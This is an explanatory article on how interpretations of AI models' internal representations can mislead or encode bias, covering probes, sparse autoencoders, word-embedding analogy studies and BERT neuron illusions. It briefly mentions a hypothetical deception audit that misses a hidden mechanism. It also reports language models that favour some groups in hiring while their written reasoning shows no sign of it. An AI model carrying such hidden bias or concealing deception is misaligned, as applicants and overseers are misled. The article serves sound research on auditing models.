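# How interpretations of AI models' internal representations can carry bias or mislead

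## What it means to interpret a learnt representation, and where bias can enter

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe what a trained model has learnt and how it arrives at its outputs. Developers of neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers, choose a training procedure and a body of data. Training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what each weight is for, so people have to interpret the finished model. They pick out some part of it and give that part a name such as "gender" or "deception". The name can be wrong even if the measurements behind it are accurate, and readers may take a correct name to mean more than it does.

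### Activations, directions, probes and features

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. At any depth, the list therefore equals the starting numbers plus all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model turns the result into an output, such as a probability for every possible next token or a score for a job applicant. The model's representation of an input is the pattern of numbers that stands for that input partway through this process. An activation is the value that one part of the model takes for that input.

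The smallest part that researchers usually try to interpret is the neuron, whose activation is a single number. A neuron with a clear meaning might respond to the word "blue" and to little else. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. This is still a hypothesis, but it has helped move much of the field from studying single neurons to studying directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons.

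Suppose, as a toy example, that a model scores applications for a warehouse job and represents each CV with three numbers (a real model would use thousands). A researcher averages the representations of some women's CVs and gets (2, 1, 0). The average for some men's CVs is (0, 1, 1). She subtracts the men's average from the women's to get (2, 0, −1), which she calls the gender direction. To find where a new CV with the representation (1.5, 3, 0.5) lies along this direction, she takes the dot product, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives (1.5 × 2) + (3 × 0) + (0.5 × −1) = 2.5. The same calculation gives 4 for the women's average and −1 for the men's. The midpoint is 1.5, so the new CV falls on the women's side. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) built race and gender directions for real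 language models in essentially this way, with an extra step that scales each entry by how much it normally varies.

A researcher can also find a direction by training a probe, which is a small classifier, instead of by subtraction. She gives the probe representations already sorted into groups, and training finds the weights that best tell the groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the attribute is encoded in the representation, meaning that someone can recover it from there. The model may still not use the attribute, in which case changing it would not change the output. A probe also can only find an attribute that somebody has already thought of, which the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as one of the method's main limits.

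Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to get round that limit. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set:

activations ≈ (a₁ × direction 1) + (a₂ × direction 2) + …

with almost all of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on at zero for any one input. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the rewritten activations and the total size of the amounts, and the second penalty is what keeps the sum short. Each direction in the set is a feature, although many papers use that word more loosely for any meaningful structure inside a model. Features come out of training without names. A well-known one, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, belongs to Anthropic's model Claude and carries the name "Golden Gate Bridge".

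An SAE loses some information when it rewrites a model's activations as features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A description based on features leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

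### From activations to a published claim

To interpret a learnt representation, a researcher chooses a question, collects examples, and picks a unit, which is the part of the representation to be explained, such as a neuron, direction or feature. The researcher then labels the unit, tests what it does, and reports the result, which other people read. Every step requires a decision that the activations do not determine.

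The way a research question is worded can introduce bias before anyone has measured anything. Asking "Where does this model store gender?" assumes that the model stores gender somewhere, and usually that there are two genders. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) measured a similar effect in a related field, audits of the decisions that models make. The experimenters asked models whether bundles of profiles were fairness tests, and included some placebo bundles with no demographic contrast. The models called 74% of the placebos fairness tests under a forced choice, but 5% when they could answer in their own words, so most of the apparent recognition came from being offered that option.

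The choice of examples matters because averages, probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all depend on the texts researchers feed in. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should also treat the unit they interpret as a hypothesis, with good reason. Two SAEs trained separately can yield different individual features even where the broader region of the representation that those features cover stays much the same, so a feature that appears in one run but not the next is a weak basis for a claim about the model.

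A person or another language model usually writes the label by looking at the activating examples, the inputs on which the unit responds most strongly, and guessing what they have in common. These guesses tend to favour concepts that people already have. For example, image models have learnt to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Anyone looking through the photographs that activate a unit responding to those fingers would be tempted to label it "fish".

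A label is therefore a guess until somebody tests it, for instance by steering, which means deliberately changing the unit's activation and observing the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* states plainly that researchers in the field have often presented guesses as conclusions. It also notes that researchers typically guess, test and revise several times, but their papers tend to present only the final description, so a reader cannot tell how many other descriptions fitted nearly as well.

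### Three meanings of "bias"

The ambiguity of the word "bias" makes this harder to discuss. According to an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, its ordinary use covers a mere leaning, a prejudice and a statistical error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides bias in AI into systemic, statistical and human kinds. These categories are for AI systems in general, but they apply to interpretation with little change.

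Prejudice that a model has learnt is a property of the model. If a firm has long passed over women, a model trained on the firm's records can learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

Distortion is a property of the method of interpretation. It is a systematic error, so it does not average out, and a researcher who repeats a study with the same unbalanced examples will get the same wrong answer, probably with more confidence. Schwartz and colleagues stress that such errors can arise without any prejudice. A borderline case arises because networks represent some features more strongly than others. *Representation biases* (2025) shows that this imbalance can mislead anyone who judges what a network computes by what stands out in its representations. The imbalance is in the model, but it is not prejudice against anybody, and the paper discusses whether "bias" is the right word for it.

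Researchers' own expectations can influence how they interpret their results. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compare looking through visualisations of a network to a Rorschach test, in which people read their own thoughts into inkblots.

### One hiring model, four outcomes

Suppose the first of the warehouse model's three numbers tracks the applicant's gender and the third tracks whether the applicant holds a forklift licence, which the job requires. The score depends only on the third number. Male and female applicants hold the licence equally often, but in the researcher's sample every man had one and no woman did, which produced the −1 in her gender direction.

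She now takes a CV and adds half of the direction, (1, 0, −0.5), to its representation to make it "more female". This reduces the third number by 0.5, which lowers the score, and she reports that the model marks women down. Her measurements are correct and her label passed a steering test, but the finding is false. The model has no such bias, and her readers only believe what she wrote, so the error comes from her method. If she had compared women and men with the same licences, the averages might have been (2, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The direction would then have been (2, 0, 0), and adding any amount of it would not have changed the score.

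Confusion of this general kind is a live worry in research on real hiring systems. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models which rank applicants can react as much to changes that have nothing to do with demographics as to changes of gender or race. A study that altered only the demographic details would have put the whole reaction down to prejudice, when some of it may be plain brittleness. (Seshadri and colleagues still conclude that such systems can discriminate. An applicant who drops down the ranking is no better off for knowing that the model is brittle.)

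In another case, the researcher uses the same careful sample but studies a different model, which was trained on the firm's past decisions and whose score falls as the first number rises. Adding the direction (2, 0, 0) lowers the score, and setting the first number to the same value for everyone closes the gap between women and men with matching CVs. The researcher reports that the model penalises women, and the firm understands her correctly. The prejudice she reports is in the model, and neither her method nor the firm's reading added any.

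Readers can also introduce bias. In the earlier example of the model that ignores gender, the researcher accurately reports that a probe can recover gender from the representation and that changing it left every score the same. A manager who already thinks such software is sexist might notice only the first finding and tell the staff that the program judges people by gender. Something similar happened in the user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). Participants drew a conclusion that went beyond what one explanation could support. When given further explanations, they tended to treat those that seemed to agree as confirmation, and some disregarded those that did not.

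The last outcome is a false negative, where the researcher misses a bias that the model has. Suppose the model penalises women only when its instructions tell it to accept the top tenth of applicants. Because none of the researcher's test examples include that instruction, she finds no gap and wrongly reports "no gender bias".

Karvonen and Marks found nearly this in commercial and open models of 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. On the simple tests used in earlier studies, the models showed minimal bias when instructed not to discriminate. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. When Karvonen and Marks shifted the activations of open models to the midpoint between the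 groups along the race and gender directions, the difference fell below 2.5%, which is decent evidence that those directions were involved in the bias. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though someone who read only the words "racial and gender bias" might well assume the reverse.

Both kinds of error harm people. Schwartz and colleagues count it as a harm in itself when a system presents someone with information that stigmatises them for their race, age or gender, and a mistaken report that a model "links" some group with crime or poor work publishes that link as a measured result. False reassurance is harder to notice, because the rejected applicant never learns that there was anything to contest and the firm has written assurance that there was not. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example from AI safety, in which a team examines 30%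 of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and announces that none exists.

An auditor who requires very strong evidence before reporting that a model is biased will wrongly report bias in fewer fair models but miss more biased ones, especially if her sample is small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, argue that a weak probe result from too little data should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

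## Questions that force a biased answer: the word-analogy case

The clearest example of a question that partly determines its own answer comes from word embeddings, which much of the language software of the 2010s used. A word embedding is a table that gives each word one list of numbers, called a vector, which stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. A program computes the vectors from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Most of the studies below examine a table that Google's word2vec program produced from news articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases.

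### The analogy query and its hidden rule

In 2013 the developers of word2vec showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors could complete analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land near "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the program gives every word d in the vocabulary a score and returns the word with the highest one:

argmax over d of [cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)]

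"Argmax over d" means "the d that makes the expression largest". The cosine (cos) measures how similar two vectors are. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A high-scoring word is close to b and c and far from a.

The usual software also excludes a, b and c when it looks for the highest score, although this rule is not in the formula. This does no harm for most analogies, because the right answer is usually a different word, as in "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan". But if the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the obvious unprejudiced answer is "doctor", which the program cannot return.

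A toy embedding shows the effect. Suppose it contains five words with three numbers each, where the first number tracks gender (positive for female) and the other two cover everything else:

- man (−1, 8, 4)
- woman (1, 8, 4)
- doctor (0, 0, 9)
- nurse (1, 4, 8)
- surgeon (−1, 4, 8)

Each vector has length 9 (for "nurse", the square root of 1 + 16 + 64), so every cosine is a dot product divided by 81. The table leaves out that divisor.

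| Candidate d | d · woman | d · man | d · doctor | Score: woman − man + doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 36 | 36 | 81 | 81 |
| nurse | 65 | 63 | 72 | 74 |
| surgeon | 63 | 65 | 72 | 70 |
| woman | 81 | 79 | 36 | 38 |
| man | 79 | 81 | 36 | 34 |

Without the rule against answering with a word from the question, the answer is "doctor", but with the rule it is "nurse". This doesn't show that the embedding treats doctors as male, since "doctor" has a zero in the gender position. It does show that "nurse" leans female, which is the only reason the answer is "nurse" rather than "surgeon". Swapping "man" and "woman" in the question changes the answer to "surgeon".

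### How one analogy became famous

The best-known biased analogy is the title of a paper by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They used the news embedding to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and the result was "homemaker". They also reported the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". The paper became one of the ten most cited from that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the example spread to popular articles whose readers could hardly check it.

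Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the rule in an appendix, where they explain that the definition excludes the input word because otherwise the closest word is often the input word itself. They also wrote a second formula that starts from only "she" and "he" and searches for pairs of words that differ in the same direction and are not too far apart. Ten US crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, such as sewing–carpentry, and at least half found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king. This result is more informative than the paper's title because it includes the pairs that showed no stereotype.

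### What happens without the rule

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code so that it could return the input words, and reran the well-known queries on the news embedding. The query that had returned "homemaker" now returned "computer_programmer". The doctor query returned "doctor", both with "man" and "woman" and with "he" and "she". When input words were excluded, the doctor query had returned "gynecologist" for "man" and "woman", and "nurse" only for "he" and "she".

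The answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" does not show that the embedding is fair, because the program often repeats the second word when input words are allowed as answers, even if that word is wrong. Nissim and colleagues also ran the standard analogy test, a set of nearly 20,000 questions with known answers, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 once input words were allowed. In most of the failures the program repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king", where the correct answer is "queen".

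Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already seen this in other word2vec embeddings. Without the rule, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why. If all vectors have length 1, the intended answer, written b\*, outscores b only when

(c − a) · (b\* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

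The left side measures how well the two differences line up, and the right side is the distance between b and the intended answer. In the toy embedding, with "nurse" as b\*, the left side is 2/81 and the right side is 9/81, so "doctor" scores well above "nurse". Fournier and colleagues measured both quantities for forty kinds of relation in the news embedding and found that the left side was usually too small for the intended answer to outscore b.

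Much of the accuracy on the standard test therefore comes from the rule, and much of the rest comes from closeness between words. Linzen tried ignoring the example pair and returning whichever word was nearest to b. For plurals, this was right 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the example pair was still right 45% of the time. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) tested a different embedding and also found that closeness contributed much more than the analogy.

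Embeddings can still contain regular relations. Fournier and colleagues compared the differences between true pairs, such as France and Paris, with those between shuffled pairs, such as France and Beijing. In several popular embeddings, the true differences were more nearly parallel. The drop to 0.21 is therefore evidence against the test more than against the embeddings. The same caution applies to bias, because the query cannot show that a word is neutral when the rule is applied, but without the rule it gives a neutral result almost regardless of what the embedding has learnt.

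In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) argue that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" has nothing to do with gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have very similar vectors (a cosine of 0.77, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs), so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the starting point, "computer programmer". The program then returns a word close to "computer programmer", and "homemaker" is fairly close, with a cosine of 0.50. For the same reason, it completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples".

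Their argument explains why the answer is a word close to "computer programmer", but it goes too far in dismissing gender. Closeness alone does not explain why the answer was "homemaker" rather than another nearby word. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she", a method that excludes no words, "homemaker" came out as the most female. The analogy probably reflects, in part, a real association between women and homemaking. It is still poor evidence that the embedding associates programming with men, which is what most people took it to show.

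### Choosing the query, the vocabulary and the answer

Nissim and colleagues also examined the choice of question. People who look for bias ask "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and seldom try the reverse. They also seldom specify what an unbiased answer would be. "He is to actor as she is to what?" has an obvious one, "actress", but English has no separate word for a female doctor. The top ten answers to the doctor question included "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife", which fit a different reading, in which "woman" describes the patient. The embedding answers "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" with "veterinarian", which gives some support to that reading.

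The size of the vocabulary matters too. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words before filtering them further, and Nissim and colleagues note that they gave no reason for that number. "Gynecologist" is word number 51,839 and so just misses the cut. "Computer_programmer" is number 57,255, which means that the pair-finding formula, with its original settings, could not have produced the analogy in the paper's title. (The title came from the simpler formula.) Nissim and colleagues varied both the vocabulary and the largest distance that the pair-finding formula allows between two words, and asked for the woman's counterpart to "doctor" each time:

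| Vocabulary | Distance limit 0.8 | Distance limit 1.0 (original) | Distance limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words (original) | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| All words | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse_midwife |

Someone who wanted to show that the embedding is sexist could choose a setting that gives "nurse", and someone who wanted to defend it could choose one that gives "doctors". Neither would have to falsify anything, and there is no list of correct answers to tune the settings against.

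Researchers also choose which answers to publish. In the most troubling example, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained embeddings on posts by American Reddit users and published racial and religious analogies from them in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of these analogies in the opening speech of its 2019 conference. According to Nissim and colleagues, who checked with the researchers, the queries for the first version of the paper had been run backwards. The program had completed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" with "police", which is the reverse of the analogy in the title. The researchers were looking for prejudice against Black people and took this output as evidence of it.

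Manzini and colleagues corrected the queries in later versions and changed the examples. One new example was that Christian is to "familial" as Muslim is to "warzone". When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average. The top five answers were "familial", "domestic", "marital", "bilateral" and "mutual". Another published answer, "servicemen", ranked about 212th.

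Those positions should be treated with some care because they come from a reconstruction. Manzini and colleagues write that they used the analogy task of Bolukbasi and colleagues and kept only analogies that appeared in all five of the embeddings they trained. Nissim and colleagues could not tell which formula that meant, so they tried three and reported the positions for the one that came closest. Under all three, four of the six examples were missing from the top ten. This does not show that anyone searched through 7,000 words to find an offensive one, but the original table gives no positions, so its readers could not distinguish a first answer from a very distant one. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the tenth answer also print the nine above it.

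### Which words stand for "male" and "female"?

Many researchers avoid analogies and measure bias directly. They subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a gender direction, then score each word along it. A positive score means the word leans female. This method needs no exclusion rule and can score a word at zero, but researchers still have to choose the word pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of word pair matters. They scored 320 professions with ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John and gal–guy, using four published measures of bias (two of which are identical when there is only one pair). On three of the measures, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten pairs, and on the fourth, fewer than 15% did. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he but female with woman–man. Small changes to the word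 had similar effects. On another measure, with she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

The geometry partly explains the reversals. The ten gender directions have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, an angle of 60 degrees, so a word nearly at right angles to all of them can easily fall on the female side of one and the male side of another. Some of the reversals therefore involve words that hardly lean either way, and counting these equally with the rest overstates their importance. But such words can't account for all of the disagreement, because changing the pair moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation about two thirds of the time.

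The method does better on words with strong associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had asked crowd workers to list words that are male or female by definition or by stereotype, and each of the ten pairs sorted 75% to 93% of these words correctly. When removing bias, Bolukbasi's team combined the ten pairs into one direction to reduce the influence of any single pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested the pairs one at a time. A claim that the news embedding links "sewing" with women is fairly safe, but a claim about "surgeon" should come with results for several pairs.

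The same problem affects longer word lists. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists from 18 well-cited papers on measuring bias and found that some contained stereotypes. One list meant to represent domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who used it to test whether a text links women with housework would partly be testing whether the text links women with mothers. Antoniak and Mimno also measured how close "women" stood to "unpleasant" in embeddings trained on different sets of book reviews. The result varied widely with the list they used for women when the reviews were of history books and biographies, but hardly varied when they were of romance novels.

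### Evidence that embeddings do carry social bias

Nissim and colleagues criticize the analogies but still say that embeddings contain human biases that need attention. The abstract in the journal's record calls the data, observed as they are, "biased enough". Measurements that could have found no bias are better evidence of it than the analogies.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. The test takes two groups of words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attributes, such as career words and family words. For each name, it computes the average cosine similarity with the career words minus the average with the family words, then compares the two groups of names. The gap between the groups would be close to zero if their associations with career and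 family words were similar. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, the test reshuffles the names between the groups many times and counts how often a gap at least as large appears.

Caliskan and colleagues applied this test to an embedding trained on text from the web and reproduced a range of biases known from psychology. Career words were closer to male names, and pleasant words were closer to European-American names than to African-American ones. *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy about the same work, explains that "bias" here has a morally neutral sense. The term covers prejudice, facts about who holds which job, and harmless associations such as flowers with pleasantness.

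The test also has weaknesses. It depends on word lists, which have the problems Antoniak and Mimno describe. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) warns that the test systematically overestimates bias, citing a proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues. The size of a gap is therefore less reliable than the finding that a gap exists.

Comparison with outside facts provides firmer support. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men in the news embedding. The share of women in each occupation in the United States accounted for 46% of the variation in this measure. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women showed no measurable bias, as they should if the measure works, whereas the analogy query could never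 show an absence of bias. Crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is tracked the embedding even more closely than the employment figures did. When one statistical model included both, only the ratings still helped predict the embedding's bias. The embedding had therefore apparently reflected people's stereotypes as well as the facts of employment.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the analogies can also make bias look smaller than it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed "debiasing" an embedding by removing the gender direction from words that ought to be neutral. Afterwards, crowd workers saw stereotypes in 6% of the top analogies, down from 19%. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words from the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then grouped the debiased vectors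 for these words into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender lean for 92.5% of the words. For example, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Not all of that leftover pattern is prejudice. The most female words on their list included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which would probably group together in any embedding because of their subject. But Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words from a larger list, and it recovered the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, so the pattern extends well beyond a few obvious cases. They call the analogies "party tricks" and argue that a program which screens CVs is more likely to discriminate by picking up such clusters. (Whether bias scores taken from inside a model predict harm in use is a separate question.)

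The general claim that embeddings trained on ordinary text absorb stereotypes about gender and race still holds. The famous analogies add little support for it and are weak evidence about the particular words they name. A reader who knows only the analogy cannot tell whether the bias came from the news articles or from the rule for choosing the answer.

### Do studies of language models repeat the mistake?

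Research on language models mostly no longer uses the exclusion rule. These models compute a new representation for each word in each sentence, and Nissim and colleagues observed in 2019 that researchers studying them no longer used the analogy task to look for bias. A chatbot that completes the doctor analogy in ordinary text can write "doctor".

The word lists have stayed in use longer. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) adapted the association test to language models by placing its words in template sentences such as "he likes" followed by a career or family word. The templates give each word a context, but the researcher still chooses the words, and now the sentences too. Antoniak and Mimno expect the instability they found to carry over to such models, though they tested only the older kind of embedding. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022),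 the field had no agreed standard for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure.

Forced answers can still mislead in newer studies. In the 2026 audit experiment, models mistook far more placebo bundles for fairness tests when they had to pick from fixed options. The placebos exposed the problem, and an analogy study could include a similar control by letting the query return its input words and testing it on pairs where the right answer is known, such as king and queen. If the query doesn't return "queen", its answer for "doctor" isn't worth reporting.

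## Patterns that depend on the examples shown, or appear where nothing was learnt

The analogy query misled people because a rule limited which words it could return. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking a more open question, such as which texts a part of the model responds to most strongly. But the answer still depends on which texts they search, and convincing patterns sometimes appear even in an untrained network.

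### How a unit is read from its activating examples

The researcher picks a unit and runs a large collection of texts (a corpus) through the model. For each text, she records the unit's activation (for a direction, the dot product from the warehouse example). She sorts the texts by activation, reads the top ten or so, and looks for something they share to use as the unit's label.

The label therefore rests on very little of the evidence. Ten sentences are 0.006% of a corpus of 164,246 (the size of one used below), and they all come from one end of the scale. She doesn't learn how the unit behaves on the remaining sentences, or on kinds of text the corpus lacks.

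### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly patterns that depend on the examples shown can mislead. They studied BERT, a language model from Google whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron.

The researchers first searched Quora questions for the sentences that most activated neuron 221. The top results asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash, so "song titles" looked like a good label. They then used the same model to search Wikipedia passages and a corpus of novels. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

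To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They examined the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. For comparison, they drew 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

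| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Most of the patterns were real, since the annotators found far fewer in random sentences. But the patterns did not carry over from one corpus to another. The annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns for each neuron across the four corpora.

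In the second row of the table, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit within the model.

In this study, each corpus contributed only five to twelve sets for any row of the table, and the main experiment covered only one layer of one model. An informal look at two earlier layers suggested they had the same problem.

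### Why one neuron has several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's representations, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's representation space. The Quora question furthest along some direction can therefore be far from the sentence in a novel that is furthest along the same direction. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mountain villages and those in Norway are fishing ports, and you couldn't learn what "north" means from the features of either group.

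This explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, local clustering, helps explain why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar representations, so if one question about a song lies at the far end of a direction, other questions about songs probably lie near it. The top ten then share a topic because they are close together, even if the topic does not become steadily more common along the direction.

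To test this, the team compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full representation. The two sets of distances overlapped more for units with a pattern (0.026 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match) than for units without one (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both overlaps are small, so the test is stronger evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it is their main cause.

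In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. Removing the furthest 10% of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is the annotators. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, which suggests that some of the patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

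BERT does have directions whose meaning holds across corpora. The team sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, since randomly ordered bands would show a trend in one corpus about once in 60 tries and in all four about once in 13 million. The words that showed the trend in all four corpora for the most neurons were mostly common ones such as "can" and "is", but "she" also did so for 70 neurons. Information about "she" was therefore fairly stable but spread over many neurons, so a search for a single "she" neuron would have missed it.

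### Units named after social groups

A wrong label can do more harm when it names a group of people than when it names something like song titles. Suppose a unit responds to descriptions of official procedures, and a researcher searches only news reports about migration. The top ten sentences describe asylum hearings, visa appeals and deportation orders, so she labels the unit "immigrants". A colleague who searches business news finds merger filings and tax audits and labels the same unit "regulation". If the first researcher later sees the unit respond to reports of criminal trials, she may claim that the model associates immigrants with crime. Her finding would involve immigrants only because of the corpus she chose. The model might still have that prejudice, but this unit would not be evidence for or against it.

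The same risk applies to directions used to measure or remove bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that using these directions in models of whole sentences could have unintended effects unless researchers first check the directions on several datasets.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the label given to a neuron decides whether a model counts as biased. The model translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor", and chooses the masculine "el". Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. In their data, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man, so the neuron's activating examples fit "doctor" and "male" equally well. If the neuron means "doctor", the model is assigning gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it means "male", it merely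 expresses the person's gender, and its role in choosing "el" does not imply bias.

No number of further examples of the same kind would show whether a pattern reflects a group or the context in which that group usually appears. Researchers would need sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not. In real text, a group and its usual context overlap only partially, but a top-ten list selects the most typical cases, where the two are hardest to separate. A label that names a group therefore needs testing on texts where the group appears outside that context, and on texts where a different group appears in it.

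### Sparse autoencoders depend on their training text too

The problem seen in BERT, an older model, persists with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers train an SAE on one body of text and label its features using the same text or another, so both the features and their labels depend on the choice of text.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests. They describe a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat text but that failed to carry over to web text. The original study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, reports the failure slightly differently. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings, one using web text and the other using real conversations with chatbots. They already had a refusal direction to look for, which was the difference between the averages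 for harmful and harmless instructions, calculated as in the warehouse example.

The SAE trained on conversations captured the refusal direction well. Its two most relevant features activated at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The two most relevant features from the web-text SAE activated at the end of the chatbot's answers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers needed more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature from the conversation SAE did.

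A general quality check would have given little warning of this. On chat data, the web-text SAE still explained 75% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 81% for the SAE trained on conversations. The authors suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the SAE to have learnt a dedicated feature for them, even with 32,768 features available. It instead had a broader harm feature, which activated on words such as "bomb". They call these results preliminary because they tested one small model and trained a single SAE on each dataset.

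An experiment with artificial data supports their guess about rarity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, which would normally be considered a decent result. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real language. If real SAEs behave similarly, they may well have no feature for a minority dialect or a small religious group, and an auditor who searched the labels for one would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent that group.

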